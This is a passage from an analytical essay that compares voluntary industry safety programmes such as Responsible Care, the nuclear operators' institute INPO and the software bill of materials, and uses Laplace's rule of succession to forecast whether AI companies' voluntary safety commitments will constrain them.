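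Certification may have brought a modest improvement that a study of this size missed, because serious accidents are rare. But a certifier can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction program even if the company's waste doesn't fall. Likewise, an audit confirming that an AI lab follows its own safety framework may not change the lab's conduct if the framework requires little.

The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the program, nobody can tell how much of the reduction is due to the code.

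### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities set it up in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams inspect every nuclear plant, and it accredits training and analyzes accidents and near misses. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, and the country has had no nuclear accident since. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

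INPO is voluntary only in a limited sense, because the NRC can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They draw on the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that INPO had few members and that regulation limited competition among them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs would lose money, but was unlikely to lose customers to a rival that had skipped the repairs.

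The utilities also share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which the NRC reported on to Congress in 2021, the owners of other reactors have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected. The blogger Jack Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, insurers have made safety inspections a condition of doing business in nuclear power, which nobody is known to have done in AI.

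It is still hard to say how much of the safety record is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. INPO's inspections have missed problems, too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

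After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a White House commission considered recommending an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An industry that copied INPO's inspections but had no regulator with the power to close a plant would be copying only part of the nuclear arrangement.

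### The software bill of materials

NTIA itself had more success with a later subject, the software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program. If researchers find a flaw in a common component, a buyer with the list can quickly check which of its programs contain it. NTIA began hosting talks on the idea in 2018 and again left the participants to write the documents.

This time the government had a use for the results when it bought software. A May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity made the security of purchased software a federal priority. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to require software producers to attest that they followed secure practices, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk Based Approach*. However, Crowell's *Going Hard on Software* reports that agencies had to obtain a bill of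 materials only "as needed".

The requirement lasted just over three years. Vought (2026) withdrew the 2022 memorandum on January 23 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling its processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still require a bill of materials in their contracts, but they no longer have to obtain attestations from software producers. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier tools as discretionary.

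This history suggests that NTIA's hands-off method was not the only reason the privacy codes fell short, since the same agency produced something useful by similar means. The subject was easier because buyers wanted the lists for their own protection and few sellers had a business that depended on hiding their components. But a later memorandum can remove a policy that an earlier one put in place, so AI companies that accept safety terms to win federal contracts might keep them only until the purchasing rules change.

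### What the better programs had in common

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed three features of effective programmes. Someone outside the industry can put pressure on members, someone impartial checks them, and there is a forum for revising the rules.

| Program | Outside pressure | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
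| Do Not Track | Weak until California's law | Nobody | Too little use to become a standard |
| Responsible Care | Mostly public opinion | Members themselves, then certifiers | No faster cuts in emissions, mixed evidence on accidents |
| INPO | A regulator that can close plants, and shared liability | INPO's own inspectors | Universal membership and a good safety record |
| Software bill of materials | Federal purchasing rules, since withdrawn | Mostly the sellers | A usable tool that agencies may request |

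Since 2005, Responsible Care has had all of these features except strong outside pressure, and adding the certifiers made no measurable difference. INPO has all three. Two programs are too few to settle the matter, especially as they also differ in how much their members compete. Still, the comparison suggests that checking works best when somebody can act on a bad result. This supports Kaminski's argument about penalty defaults with evidence from outside privacy.

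### From three cases to a forecast

A simple calculation shows how far the three privacy codes alone can take a forecast. Call *r* the chance that a voluntary code constrains companies, and suppose that before seeing any cases we consider every value of *r* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of three failures in a row is (1 − *r*)³. Weighting each value of *r* by that chance gives an average of

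∫ *r*(1 − *r*)³ d*r* ÷ ∫ (1 − *r*)³ d*r* = (1/20) ÷ (1/4) = 1/5

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. So after no successes in three cases, the next case has a one-in-five chance. The general formula, called Laplace's rule of succession, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *s* successes in *n* cases.

The forecast depends heavily on what counts as success.

| Definition of success | Privacy codes that met it | Forecast for the next case |
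|---|---|---|
| The participants finished a document | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| A leading privacy group supported it | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Companies are known to have put it into practice | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| It is known to have led companies to make a serious sacrifice | 0 of 3 | 20% |

A government official and a safety researcher could therefore agree on every fact about the three codes and still forecast 80% and 20%. Only the last definition comes close to what matters for dangerous AI, but it has the worst data because nobody counted how many companies followed the face recognition and drone practices.

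Adding other programmes changes the forecast less than one might expect. If Do Not Track and Responsible Care count as failures and INPO as a success, one case in six succeeded and the forecast is 25%. Adding the software bill of materials makes it 33% if that counts as a success and 22% if it counts as a failure. But these programmes are not a random sample. People write about INPO because it worked, and King and Lenox could study the chemical industry because the law required companies to report their emissions.

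The three privacy codes also shared a convener, a period and a gap in the law, so they provide less evidence than three independent trials would. If those shared conditions settled the outcome in advance, the three failures count as one, and the formula gives 1/3 instead of 1/5. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction would treat them as 1.5 independent cases, which gives about 29%. Do Not Track had a different host but adds little independent evidence, because it ran in the same years, under the same law and with some of the same advocates and trade groups.

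Whether AI companies face those conditions too is more important. Excluding the programs with strong outside pressure leaves five cases and no successes, which gives a forecast of 14%. INPO alone, the one clear case with such pressure, would give 67%. Someone who thought AI equally likely to belong in either group would forecast about 40%. One case is far too few to take the 67% seriously, but the spread shows that the forecast depends much more on which group AI belongs in than on adding another case or two.

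### How AI differs from the privacy codes

Whether the differences make a company more or less likely to keep a promise depends on the promise. Publishing a report or adding a safeguard is a modest sacrifice that outsiders can usually see, while holding back a valuable model is a much larger sacrifice.

| Difference | Forecast for modest sacrifices | Forecast for holding back a model |
|---|---|---|
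| Companies write their own policies | Up | Down |
| Only a handful of companies | Up | Up, if they can check on one another |
| Far closer scrutiny | Up | Slightly up |
| Graver harm | Up | Up, mainly after an accident |
| Racing between companies | Little change | Strongly down |
| Statutes behind some promises | Up | Slightly up so far |

Frontier safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care more than NTIA's codes, because AI companies can strengthen or weaken their own policies alone, and chemical companies also chose their own targets. That resemblance should lower expectations for the most expensive promises.

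The small number of frontier AI companies is the best reason for optimism, and INPO is the best evidence that small numbers help. When a programme has few members, they can watch one another closely, and none can go unnoticed. But the utilities in INPO mostly didn't compete for customers, as frontier AI companies do.

AI companies, which have been scored on their White House commitments, face far closer scrutiny than the app developers did. That scrutiny should raise the forecast of compliance most for promises that outsiders can check from public documents. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be nearly impossible in many industries, because it relied on compulsory reports of what each plant had released. AI has no equivalent public register of dangerous test results or losses of control, so researchers can't yet test whether companies that made a promise are safer than companies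 that didn't.

Graver harm gives governments more reason to step in and employees more reason to object. It can also make companies depend on one another, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities. But companies can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened. A lab can neglect a precaution for years, see no harm, and conclude that the precaution was unnecessary. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 were probably more instructive than warnings, because they were serious enough to alarm people without being catastrophic.

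AI companies' own record should soon count for more than any of these comparisons. For commitments that require modest sacrifices, a forecaster might start from the 40% in the table of definitions (odds of 2 to 3). If Anthropic's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 but not Claude Sonnet 4 was three times as likely if its framework was constraining it as if it wasn't, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. For commitments to hold back a model, the forecaster might start from 20% (odds of 1 to 4). If Anthropic's withdrawal of its general promise to pause was twice as likely if such promises don't constrain companies as if they do, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or 11%. The multipliers of three and two are guesses, and readers who weigh the two episodes differently can change them. But any plausible choice moves the two forecasts further apart, so a single figure for "AI commitments" would be too low for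 the easy promises and too high for the hard ones.
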